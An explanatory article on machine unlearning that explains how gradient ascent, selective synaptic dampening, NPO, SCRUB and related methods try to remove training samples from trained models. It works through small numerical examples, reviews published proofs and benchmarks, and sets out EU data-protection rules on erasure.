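# Removing identified training samples by gradient ascent and selective synaptic dampening, and why neither guarantees erasure

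## What it means to remove a training sample from a trained model

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it resembles the model that training without certain samples would have produced, using less computation than retraining. Two methods are gradient ascent, which adjusts the model to increase its error on those samples, and selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the parameters that are unusually important for them. Neither method comes with a proof that the samples' influence is gone.

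People want training samples removed for different reasons. A patient may withdraw consent for the use of a scan, a publisher's licence may expire, or an engineer may discover that an outsider tampered with part of the data. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced the dampening method and gave privacy law as one motive, along with the removal of harmful, manipulated or outdated information. What counts as success depends on the reason for removal. The patient cares whether anyone can still learn about the scan from the model, while the engineer mostly wants the misbehaviour to stop.

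### How a sample gets into the weights

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. The calculation depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. These start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs for the training samples are mostly right.

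The adjustment needs a measure of error, the loss. For a classifier this is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cat has a loss of 0.11 on that sample; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6. Language models use the same measure, with the next token (a word or a piece of one) in place of the label. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A training step moves every weight a short way against its slope:

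θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θₜ is the full set of weights after t steps, Bₜ is the small batch of samples used in the step, and ∇L is the gradient of the average loss on that batch. The learning rate η is a small positive number that scales the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually passing over the whole data set more than once.

After each training step, the program can discard the batch. The sample then remains only as a slight shift in the weights, so deleting its file keeps it out of the next training run but doesn't change the existing model. Similarly, shredding one pupil's exam paper doesn't change a class average that has already been calculated. But anyone who knows that pupil's mark and the size of the class can work out the average without it. Nobody has an equivalent correction for deep neural networks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in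 *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, describe defining and tracing the influence of one person's data on the final weights as an open research problem.

### Why the influence is hard to trace

Removing a sample is difficult partly because the gradient at each step in the formula above depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier step. Suppose a model has a single weight w that starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and each sample is a number. The loss on a sample y is ½(w − y)², so the gradient is w − y. Training first on the sample 10 moves the weight from 0 to 5. Training next on the sample 2 moves it from 5 to 3.5.

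Suppose the owner of the 10 withdraws it. Its step added 5 to the weight, and subtracting 5 from 3.5 leaves −1.5. But training on the 2 alone would have moved the weight from 0 to 1. The subtraction gives the wrong weight because the 10 also changed the next step, from a rise of 1 to a fall of 1.5. A real training run has many later steps, and a single sample can change all of them.

Simple subtraction would therefore not work even with a complete log of the training run. Foster and colleagues point out that storing the samples and weight updates for every batch also adds significant overhead, and that the log cannot be created after training.

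Hayes and colleagues note that two networks trained on the same data can end with dissimilar weights simply because training starts from random weights and usually takes the samples in random order. Two networks with different weights can also compute identical outputs, because swapping two internal units along with their connections reorders the weights without changing the function. Training without the sample could therefore have produced many different sets of weights, some likelier than others (a distribution), and a claim that the sample's influence has left the weights has to refer to that whole distribution.

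Samples also differ greatly in how much they affect a trained network. A network would have learned most of what it learns from one more photograph of a cat from the other cat photographs anyway. By contrast, a network has memorised a sample if it gets that sample right only because the sample was in the training data. For example, if a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "truck", no other photograph supports that label, so a network that answers "truck" for it has almost certainly stored something specific to that photograph. A telephone number that appears on only one web page is a similar case for a language model.

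Foster and colleagues cite Feldman (2020) and others for the finding that deep networks memorise specific training examples. They distinguish this specialised information from general information. In a photograph of a person, for example, detecting that someone is present uses general information, while identifying that person uses specialised information. They consider general information little or no threat to privacy. Their dampening method depends on the further assumption that the two kinds of information are stored in different weights.

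### The retrained model as the standard

Researchers divide the training data into a forget set, which contains the identified samples whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, which contains everything else. Training on both sets produces the original model. Training from scratch on the retain set alone produces the retrained model, which is the standard of comparison for unlearning.

"Forgetting" a sample has at least three meanings, and a model can satisfy one without satisfying another. In the loosest sense, the model no longer outputs the sample. For example, a language model stops reciting a paragraph it used to recite. This is easy to check for any given prompt, but a filter between the model and its users can achieve it without changing the weights.

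A more demanding meaning is that no test can show that the sample was used. Someone who has the model and the sample and tries to guess whether the sample was in the training data (membership inference) does no better than chance. The most demanding meaning is that the weights are what training without the sample would have produced. Because training is partly random, this means that the unlearned model and the retrained model come from the same distribution. Hayes and colleagues observe that even the best possible test is then no better than random guessing.

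A model retrained without the withdrawn paragraph may well still reproduce it if other pages in the retain set quote it, so matching the retrained model doesn't guarantee that the paragraph won't appear in the output. Failure to reproduce the paragraph isn't proof of a match either. If a model does poorly on that paragraph but well on similar ones, an observer has good reason to suspect that someone targeted it specifically.

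Unlearning should lower the original model's confidence on the forget set only to the level it would have on unseen samples, so a high error on the forget set is the wrong goal. Suppose a training set includes 5,000 photographs of cats, and the owner of one ordinary picture asks for its removal. A model retrained without that picture still learns from the other 4,999. If it labels 95 per cent of new cat photographs correctly, it has about a 95 per cent chance of labelling the removed one correctly, because that photograph is also new to it. If unlearning makes the original model mislabel an obvious cat, it has gone too far.

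The right target also depends on what is in the forget set. Foster and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers with three kinds of removal request: a whole class, a subclass such as rockets within vehicles, and 100 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A network trained without any examples of a class has not learned to predict it, so accuracy near zero is correct for the whole-class request. A network retrained without rockets may still classify a rocket as a vehicle because it learned from other vehicles. A network retrained without the 100 random images should be about as accurate on them as on new images.

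For the mislabelled cat, by contrast, the retrained model would most likely answer "cat", so its loss on the label "truck" would be high, and unlearning should raise the loss by a large amount. In every case, the correct loss is the one the retrained model gives. The only sure way to find it is to retrain, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning gives the same distribution of models as retraining without the sample. Full retraining meets this definition by default, but it can be expensive. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. They also describe an exact method by Bourtoule and colleagues that avoids full retraining by splitting the training data into separate shards, training one model on each, and combining the models' predictions. To delete a sample, the developer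 retrains only the model whose shard held it.

With twenty equal shards, one deletion request takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining, but twenty requests that fall in different shards take about as much as full retraining. Each model also learns from only a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy unless the data set is large, and every prediction requires running all twenty models. The developer has to choose this design before training begins, so it cannot be applied to a model that already exists as a single network.

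Approximate unlearning, which Hayes and colleagues call inexact, starts from the original model's weights and alters them. It usually aims to use less compute than retraining, to end close to the retrained model, and to keep accuracy on new data roughly unchanged. Compute and accuracy are fairly easy to measure, but closeness is harder, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. The distance between two sets of weights is difficult to interpret because two retrained models can themselves be far apart. Comparing whole distributions of models requires many retrained and many unlearned models, which takes a lot of compute. Researchers therefore tend to compare the models' outputs.

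A few approximate methods have a proven upper bound on the information that remains in the model, but Hayes and colleagues report that these methods do not scale. The others, including gradient ascent and selective synaptic dampening, rely on experimental evidence.

### The legal duty to erase

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data on any of several grounds, such as when the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR across countries, counts this among the most frequently exercised GDPR rights. The right has exceptions, and several national authorities were uncertain or inconsistent in applying them, according to Matheson's *EDPB publishes CEF report on the right to erasure*, a law firm's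 summary. Authorities can also order erasure without a request, though Velli (2024) notes that erasure may be technically complex for AI models. Article 17 does not mention trained models, so whether it applies to them depends largely on whether the weights contain personal data.

In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that authorities must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must leave only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals or obtain it through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used. This test concerns what people can get out of the model and does not require its weights to match those of a retrained model. If a developer trained on data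 unlawfully, an authority may order the erasure of part of the data set or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, of the whole data set or the model itself. The board mentions retraining as a possible remedy and lists unlearning among the optional safeguards. Developers could let people report memorised data and then assess unlearning techniques in response.

Later guidance deals with unlearning more directly. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft open for comment until 30 October 2026, state that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. For sensitive data, such as health information, the board expects developers to filter outputs now and consider unlearning in the longer term. Unlearning could become an alternative to filters or retraining if the algorithms "can guarantee deletion of specific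 data".

On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a position on amending the GDPR. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that companies would have to delete sensitive data they find in their training data or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. The fallback is forgetting in the loosest sense, in which the model's users no longer see the data. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* objects that developers have little practical guidance on how to erase sensitive data once it is embedded in a trained model.

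## Gradient ascent: the update and when it matches retraining

Gradient ascent is a training step with its sign reversed. It moves the weights along the gradient of the loss instead of against it, using only the forget set:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η g_f(θₖ)

Here θ₀ denotes the original model's weights, η is the step size, and g_f is the gradient of the loss averaged over the forget set, at the current weights. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trace the method to a 2020 paper by Golatkar and colleagues, who called it NegGrad. Gradient ascent needs no retain set and no record of the training run, and one step takes about as much compute as a training step on the same number of samples.

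The developer typically loads the original weights, passes the forget set through the model, calculates the gradient of the loss, adds η times that gradient to the weights, and repeats from the new weights until a stopping rule applies. For example, a model with a single weight w might give a sample's label the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If training has brought p to 0.9, then w is 2.20 and the loss is 0.11. The gradient is −(1 − p), or −0.1, so an ascent step with η = 1 lowers w to 2.10 and p to 0.89.

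At this rate it takes 11 steps to bring p down to 0.5, but only six more to bring it below 0.01. The steps get longer because 1 − p grows as p falls. In ordinary training they get shorter, because the gradient shrinks as p approaches 1. Once p is close to 0, each ascent step lowers w and raises the loss by almost 1. The loss has no upper limit, so ascent never converges, and you can't tell from the update when the loss equals that of the retrained model.

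### Why ascent does not run training backwards

The usual argument for gradient ascent is that raising the loss on the forget set approximately reverses the training steps that lowered it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the rationale behind many unlearning methods for language models. But the original steps started from different weights than ascent does, and later training steps built on them.

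Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, made this precise by expanding a whole training run around its starting weights. For a run of t steps on samples x₀, x₁ and so on, the final weights are approximately

θₜ ≈ θ₀ − η Σᵢ ∇L(θ₀; xᵢ) + Σᵢ f(i)

The formula takes every gradient at the starting weights θ₀, so the corrections f(i) account for how earlier steps moved the weights. Each correction equals −η times the Hessian of the loss on xᵢ, multiplied by the total change in the weights before step i. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes as each weight changes. The total change includes all earlier corrections, so one sample's effect spreads through the rest of the run.

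This formula exactly fits the earlier example, in which a single weight starts at 0 and trains on the sample 10 and then the sample 2, with a learning rate of 0.5. At weight 0 the two gradients are −10 and −2, which together contribute 0.5 × 12 = 6. The curvature is 1 and the weight had already moved by 5 before the step on the 2, so the correction for that step is −0.5 × 1 × 5 = −2.5. The total is 3.5, the weight that training reached. Removing the 10 properly requires subtracting both its own term, 5, and the correction it caused, −2.5, which leaves 1, the retrained weight.

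Gradient ascent uses neither of these quantities. At the final weight of 3.5, the gradient for the 10 is −6.5 instead of the original −10, and an ascent step with the original step size gives 3.5 − 3.25 = 0.25. A step size of about 0.385 would give the retrained weight of 1, but choosing it would require already knowing that weight.

Thudi and colleagues propose a cheap removal step based on their formula. It adds back the sample's gradient at the starting weights, multiplied by ηm/b, where m is the number of passes over the data and b is the batch size. The developer has to have saved the starting weights, and the corrections stay in the model. With batches of a single sample, calculating all the corrections that involve one sample costs at least as much as the training run itself. With larger batches the cost falls to about 1/b of training, which can still be a lot. To estimate what the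 cheap step leaves behind, they derived the quantity

e = η² · (‖θₜ − θ₀‖ / t) · σ · (t² − t)/2

where ‖θₜ − θ₀‖ is the distance between the starting and final weights and σ is the average, over the run, of the Hessian's largest singular value, a measure of the steepest curvature. They trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and e rose almost in a straight line with the number of training steps. By this estimate a sample from a brief fine-tuning run is easier to remove than one from a long training run.

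### The removal formula behind the update

Ascent has a better justification if one ignores the path of training and looks only at where it ends. Suppose training has reached weights θ* that minimise the average loss over n samples. At a minimum the average gradient is zero:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ*) = 0

Now remove the sample z. The new minimum θ′ satisfies the same condition without that sample's term:

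(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ′) − (1/n) ∇ℓ(z, θ′) = 0

If θ′ lies close to θ*, the average gradient over all n samples at θ′ is roughly H(θ′ − θ*), where H is the Hessian of the average loss at θ*. The gradient for z barely changes over such a short distance, so its value at θ* will do. Substituting both approximations and solving for θ′ gives

θ′ ≈ θ* + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

This is the influence-function formula. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from it. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts one sample's gradient into a shift of the minimum. Even a large gradient corresponds to a small shift where the average loss curves steeply, while a small gradient can correspond to a large shift where the loss is nearly flat.

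Gradient ascent keeps the gradient and replaces (1/n)H⁻¹ with a single number, the step size η, so the Hessian doesn't have to be computed or inverted. For a network with 10 million weights, the Hessian has 100 trillion entries, and the number of operations needed to invert it directly grows with the cube of the number of weights. Liu and colleagues also derive the ascent update another way. Adding a sample whose gradient is opposite to that of z would cancel the influence of z, and a training step on that sample is the same calculation as an ascent step on z. They warn that without the Hessian to limit it, the update may "over-forget" the sample and fail to account for the gradients of the remaining data.

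Even the full formula is only an approximation. It requires that training has reached a minimum and that the removal shifts this minimum only slightly, but developers usually stop training a deep network before it reaches one. *IMU* (2025), which proposes a related unlearning method, adds that the derivation assumes a sufficiently smooth loss and an invertible Hessian, and that deep networks may not strictly satisfy either condition.

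### One step, two steps and many steps

Unlearning can be checked by hand in a model with one weight, θ, trained on the samples 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, where the loss on a sample x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ equals the mean of the samples, 8. Without the 20 the mean is 5, so unlearning 20 should move θ from 8 to 5.

The gradient of the loss on the 20 is θ − 20, which is −12 at the start. One ascent step of size 1/4 gives 8 − 3 = 5, the retrained value. Continuing past that point ruins the result:

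| Ascent steps taken | θ | Gradient of the loss on the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −12 |
| 1 | 5 | −15 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −18.75 |
| 3 | −3.44 | −23.44 |
| 10 | −91.76 | −111.76 |

Each step moves θ further from 20, which makes the gradient larger and the next step longer. The distance grows by a quarter with each step, without bound, so the loss on the 20 rises past 112.5, its value under the retrained model.

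The influence formula does slightly worse than the single step here. With n = 5 and a curvature of 1, it gives 8 − 12/5 = 5.6. The error arises because the formula holds the gradient for the 20 fixed while θ moves. The correct multiplier is 1/4, whichever sample is withdrawn, because four samples remain. If the owner of the 6 asks for removal instead, the gradient is 2 and the step gives 8 + 2/4 = 8.5, which is the mean of 2, 4, 8 and 20.

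A single step size works in this example only because there is one direction to move in and one curvature. Now give each sample a second measurement, with the same values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, and add a second weight φ with the loss 50(φ − x)². The best φ is again 8 with the 20 and 5 without it, but the curvature is 100 instead of 1, so the gradient for the 20 at φ = 8 is −1,200. No single step size is right for both weights. A step size of 1/4 takes θ to 5 but φ to −292, while 1/400 takes φ to 5 but θ only to 7.97. A deep network has millions of directions, and their curvatures can differ by far more than a factor of 100.

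### A proof for shallow networks

One ascent step provably works for some models. Melamed and colleagues studied linear predictors, which classify an input by the sign of a weighted sum, and two-layer networks in which training adjusts only the first layer. Between the layers, the ReLU function turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Their proof uses a known fact about where training ends for these models. Suppose every sample has one of two labels, written yᵢ = +1 or −1, and N(θ, xᵢ) is the model's output, whose sign is the prediction. Once training has fitted all the samples, continuing with very small steps turns the weights towards a solution of the following problem, or at least towards a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for one:

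minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ N(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every sample i

The quantity yᵢ N(θ, xᵢ) is the margin, which measures how far the output lies on the correct side of zero. For a linear predictor with weights w, the solution has the form

w = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λₘyₘxₘ

where m is the number of samples and no λ is negative. Every sample's contribution is then a separate term in a sum. The gradient of the loss on a sample x points in the direction −yx, so an ascent step of exactly the right length subtracts that sample's term and leaves all the others alone.

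The remaining terms keep their λ values from the original training run. These match the values in a retrained model only if the samples barely affect one another, which the assumptions about the data ensure. Every sample must have a squared length between 0.9 and 1.1. In the network theorem, the inner product of any two samples, which measures how far they point in the same direction, must be at most ε_d/(4mn) in size, where n is the number of hidden units, m is the number of samples, and ε_d is at most 0.01. For 1,000 samples and 100 hidden units, the limit is 0.000000025. Two random samples with independent normally distributed coordinates typically have an inner product of about 1/√d in d dimensions, so even a typical pair would meet the condition only if d were around 10¹⁵. Photographs have at most millions of pixel values, and two pictures of cats are far from independent. The assumption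 excludes any retained sample that resembles the removed one.

In this theorem, Melamed and colleagues call an algorithm (ε, δ, τ)-successful if the unlearned weights point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 1 − τ, as some second set of weights that approximately satisfies the first-order conditions for the retain set. Here ε limits how far the second set of weights may be from a weighted sum of the retained samples' gradients, and δ limits how much weight that sum may give to samples whose margin is larger than required. In the network theorem τ is 82ε_d/m, which is very small.

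The theorem's ε and δ resemble the notation of differential privacy, from which researchers borrow the usual definition of certified unlearning. In that definition, ε and δ limit how much the probability of any outcome can differ between two random procedures, such as unlearning and retraining. In the theorem, ε and δ describe a single set of weights and involve no probabilities, so the theorem doesn't limit what an observer could infer about the removed sample. Melamed and colleagues call their criterion a necessary condition for successful unlearning and leave its connection to membership inference for future work. For linear predictors, the margin problem has only one solution, and they could also show that the unlearned weights point in nearly the same direction as that solution. A two-layer network can have many sets of weights that meet the conditions, so being close to one of them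 doesn't mean being close to the one retraining would find.

The theorem also assumes a specific step size, which depends on the λ of the removed sample. In an experiment with ten samples in 1,000 dimensions, steps much longer or shorter than this moved the network away from the retain-set conditions. To remove several samples at once, the algorithm gives each sample's gradient its own coefficient, whereas the ordinary update uses one step size for the whole forget set. For one artificial data set made of two clusters, Melamed and colleagues proved that the unlearned network also classifies new samples well. The theorem does not cover deeper networks or runs of many steps.

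### Ways to restrain the update

Stopping early is the way to keep gradient ascent from increasing the loss without limit that takes the least compute. For ordinary samples, a developer can stop when the loss on the forget set reaches the loss on similar unseen samples. In the mean example, the developer would stop after one step.

Another restraint is to train on the retain set at the same time. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, call this combination NegGrad+. Writing g_r for the average gradient on the retain set and c for the strength of the ascent, the update is

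θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η (g_r − c g_f)

With the five numbers, g_r is θ − 5 and g_f is θ − 20. If c is below 1 and the steps are small, descent-ascent converges to (5 − 20c)/(1 − c), where the two gradient terms cancel. This is 3.33 for c = 0.1 and 0 for c = 0.25, so the update overshoots the retrained value of 5. At c = 1 or above, it still diverges.

Only c = 0, which is plain training on the retain set, converges to 5. This result doesn't carry over to deep networks. They usually fit the retain set closely already, so g_r is small and further training on that set changes little. Kurmanji and colleagues found that such fine-tuning may preserve accuracy but fails to forget. The ascent term is meant to move the model away from the parameters where training on the retain set alone would leave it, and the developer has to tune c by trial and error.

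Liu and colleagues take a single combined step, which limits the overshoot. They removed a random 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images from ResNet-18, a common image network. The step took 19 seconds, against 424 for retraining, and left test accuracy within half a percentage point of the retrained model's. However, a membership test still gave clearly different results on the two models. The full method also adds a penalty during the original training to keep each sample's gradient small, so a developer can't apply it to a model that has already been trained. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) describes a more recent variant that combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set and also blends a small amount of fresh random values into the weights at each step.

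Gradient surgery deals with the conflict between the two gradients directly. Before each ascent step it removes the part of g_f that lies along g_r:

ḡ_f = g_f − ((g_r · g_f) / (g_r · g_r)) g_r

To a first approximation, a step along ḡ_f leaves the loss on the retain set unchanged. The update needs enough dimensions for some of g_f to remain after the part along g_r is removed. In the mean example, both gradients lie on the same line, so nothing remains and θ stays at 8. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) tested several of these updates on image generators. Plain ascent and alternating ascent and descent could both destroy abilities the model should have kept, and so could surgery unless they tuned the step size carefully. They had more success with a reversed version of surgery, which removes the part of g_r that lies along g_f and trains on the retain set with what remains.

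Kurmanji and colleagues' own method, SCRUB, compares whole sets of predictions instead of the loss on the correct label. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, and trains a second copy, the student. Let d(x; θ) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's output probabilities for an input x. This is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they agree. SCRUB minimises

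α · average of d over the retain set + γ · average loss on the retain set − average of d over the forget set

where α and γ are positive numbers that the developer sets. The student stays close to the teacher on retained samples and moves away from it on the forget set. Pursuing both aims in the same step made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set, and then finishes with several passes over the retain set alone to repair any damage.

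SCRUB tends to push the error on the forget set very high. That suits the removal of harmful behaviour, but it can reveal that someone withdrew a sample. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore added a form of early stopping called rewinding. The developer saves the model after every pass and sets aside validation samples of the same kind as the forget set. For example, if the forget set contains only pictures of one class, so does the validation set. After the last pass, the developer measures the final model's error on the validation samples and returns to the saved model whose error on the forget set is closest to that validation error. If the final model gets 6 per cent of the validation pictures wrong, the chosen model should get about 6 per cent of the forget set wrong.

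Rewinding avoids retraining but assumes that the validation samples are as difficult as the removed ones. An unusual photograph that the original model memorised has no obvious counterpart in the validation set. The average error rate can also be right while the losses on individual samples are too high or too low. Kurmanji and colleagues found SCRUB the most consistent of the methods they compared and recommended NegGrad+ as a strong baseline, but they acknowledge that SCRUB has no theoretical guarantee.

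All these combined methods need at least a sample of the retain set. *IMU* considers the case in which privacy, storage limits or ownership make it unavailable. For instance, a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model seldom has the original training data. Plain ascent is still possible without the retain set, but nothing in the update preserves the model's behavior on other data.

### Collapse in language models

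In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied gradient ascent to chosen token sequences. They reported that the models forgot these sequences and that the larger models lost little or no general ability. A few updates sometimes improved the model.

Later experiments with larger forget sets and longer runs were less successful. Many use TOFU, a benchmark published by Maini and colleagues in 2024, which contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from this data. Researchers fine-tune a language model on all 200, unlearn 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. The score for forgetting is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the two models' outputs on the forget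 set. Researchers usually accept a p-value above 0.05, which means the test found no clear difference. Finding no clear difference is weaker evidence than showing that the models match, particularly for the smallest task, which covers only two authors and 40 questions.

Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. On the 1 per cent task, the forgetting score peaked at the sixth step and then fell steeply. On the two larger tasks, the forgetting score never reached 0.05. The model's general ability dropped quickly towards zero, and its answers turned into repeated words or gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. Adding a retain-set term to the ascent did not prevent the decline.

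The cause is the same as in the one-weight model. When a sample's probability is close to zero, its gradient stays near its maximum size, so each further step moves the weights about as far as the last. In a language model, the same weights also produce grammar and common words. Ascent on an answer such as "The author was born in Lisbon" lowers the probability of the five ordinary words as well as "Lisbon". Early stopping can help, but Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment to stop varied from case to case with no discernible pattern.

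Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a method that trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats each text in the forget set as a rejected answer and drops the preferred one. Writing π(y|x) for the probability that the current model gives to the answer y after the question x, and π₀(y|x) for the original model's probability, the loss to minimise is

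L = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The gradient of this loss is the ascent gradient with each text multiplied by a weight:

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

At the start π equals π₀ and W is 1, so the first step is the same as in plain ascent. With β = 1, W falls to 0.18 when the text is ten times less likely than at the start, and to 0.002 when it is a thousand times less likely. In the one-weight run, a step at p = 0.01 would lower w by 0.02 instead of 0.99. A smaller β makes W fall later, and as β approaches zero, NPO approaches plain ascent.

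Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic classifier whose forget samples are nearly orthogonal, the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO. The drift under NPO therefore slows but never stops. The weight W depends only on how far a text's probability has dropped from its original value. A retrained model might still assign a fairly high probability to an ordinary sentence and almost none to a private telephone number, but NPO uses no information about that difference.

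On TOFU, only versions of NPO scored above the 0.05 threshold when the task was to forget 5 per cent of the authors. At 10 per cent, NPO with a retain-set term was the only method that passed the threshold while keeping most of the model's general ability. With a heavier retain-set term, it could also pass at 50 and 90 per cent. Some of this advantage may be unachievable in practice. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues reported each method at the epoch (one pass over the data) where its forgetting score was highest. Computing that score requires the retrained model, which a developer who needs unlearning doesn't have.

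Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, found that NPO itself reduced the model's general ability from 0.76 to 0.11 on the 5 per cent task. They suspected that NPO suppresses every word in a text, including the ordinary ones, so they used another language model to mark the words that carry the unwanted information. Restricting NPO to those words still reduced general ability by 74 per cent, because the loss on the unmarked words also rose. Training on the unmarked words at the same time slowed the decline considerably.

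They also changed how the method suppresses a marked word. A language model converts the raw scores of all tokens into probabilities that add up to 1, so it can make a word less likely by raising the scores of thousands of unrelated words. Their version lowers the marked word's raw score directly, which disturbs other predictions less. This version was about as effective as NPO at forgetting, and the model kept most of its general ability.

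Such methods are hard to rank across papers because their set-ups differ. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) addresses this by putting widely used benchmarks, methods and measures into one code base. It compares eight unlearning methods on ten measures and releases the resulting models so that other researchers can test them. Even if researchers agreed on a benchmark, good scores might not reflect removal. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on language models up to mid-2026 and found no method in the three families they examined that matches a model retrained without the forget set. They conclude that gradient ascent starts a new training path rather than reversing the original one, which leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

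## Why gradient ascent can move a model away from the retrained one

A developer who uses gradient ascent assumes that they can raise the loss on the forget set without much effect on what the model learned from the retain set. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that this assumption fails when the two sets are statistically dependent, for instance because both contain similar photographs of cats. Ascent then damages the model's behaviour on the retained photographs too, and in some cases even the first step moves the model away from the retrained one.

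### Random forget sets

Suppose a developer picks the forget set F at random from the training data, so that the retrained model should be about as accurate on it as on other new data. Let Acc_F be the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, and Acc_T its accuracy on the population that the data come from, which a test set estimates. For any positive number ε, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that

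P(|Acc_T − Acc_F| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

where |F| is the number of samples in the forget set. The proof gives each sample a score of 1 if the retrained model labels it correctly and 0 if not. These scores are independent, and each has an expected value of Acc_T. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of such scores can stray from its expected value, then gives the result.

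With 200 samples and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2e⁻⁴, or about 0.04. If the retrained model labels 88 per cent of new images correctly, there is at least a 96 per cent chance that it labels between 78 and 98 per cent of the 200 withdrawn images correctly. An unlearned model that gets half of them wrong is therefore very unlikely to resemble the retrained one. For 500 samples the bound falls to 0.00009. For 10 samples it is 1.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

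The lemma alone doesn't prove Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning a random set by ascent necessarily degrades the model. The original model has usually fitted the withdrawn images almost perfectly, so its accuracy on them should fall from nearly 100 per cent to about 88 per cent, and a little ascent moves it toward that level.

### When ascent moves in the wrong direction

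Stopping early can't help if the first step already goes the wrong way. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show how this happens in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, using an exponential loss that makes the equations easier to solve. Take 100 identical samples and a single weight w, with a loss of e⁻ʷ on each sample. Training also adds a ridge penalty of (λ/2)w², which discourages large weights. With λ = 0.1, training minimises

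e⁻ʷ + 0.05w²

The slope is zero where e⁻ʷ = 0.1w, or equivalently weʷ = 10. The solution is w = W(10), about 1.75, where the Lambert function W(z) is the number that gives z when multiplied by its own exponential.

Now remove 20 of the samples. The average loss over the remaining 80 is still e⁻ʷ, so the retrained weight is also W(10) and the original model needs no change. Descent-ascent, however, subtracts the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retain set:

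e⁻ʷ − e⁻ʷ + 0.05w²

The two losses cancel, leaving only the penalty, which is lowest at w = 0, where the model gives the same output for every input. Every step from 1.75 towards 0 takes the model further from the retrained one, so taking no steps gives the best result. Halving the ascent term reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because the solution is then W(5), or 1.33. A weaker ridge penalty increases the error. With λ = 0.001, the original and retrained weights are both 5.25, while descent-ascent still ends at 0.

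With several groups of samples, each with its own weight, retraining and descent-ascent can move a weight in opposite directions. For example, suppose a developer withdraws 100 of 1,000 training samples, including 5 of the 105 samples in one group. Retraining raises this group's share of the data from 10.5 to 11.1 per cent, and with λ = 0.01, its weight rises from 1.78 to 1.81. Descent-ascent lowers the weight to 1.44, because the ascent term pushes the weight down however small the group's share of the forget set is.

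If 100 samples remain in the group, this conflict arises when 2 to 11 are removed. If 12 or more are removed, retraining also lowers the weight, so descent-ascent starts in the right direction. But its objective then has no minimum, and the weight falls without limit.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found the same conflict numerically across a wide range of cases where the retained and withdrawn samples are similar but not identical. They also showed that, when the steps are small, alternating between descent and ascent gives almost the same solution as combining them. They acknowledge that the models in these proofs are very simple and that extending the results to multi-layer networks would be difficult.

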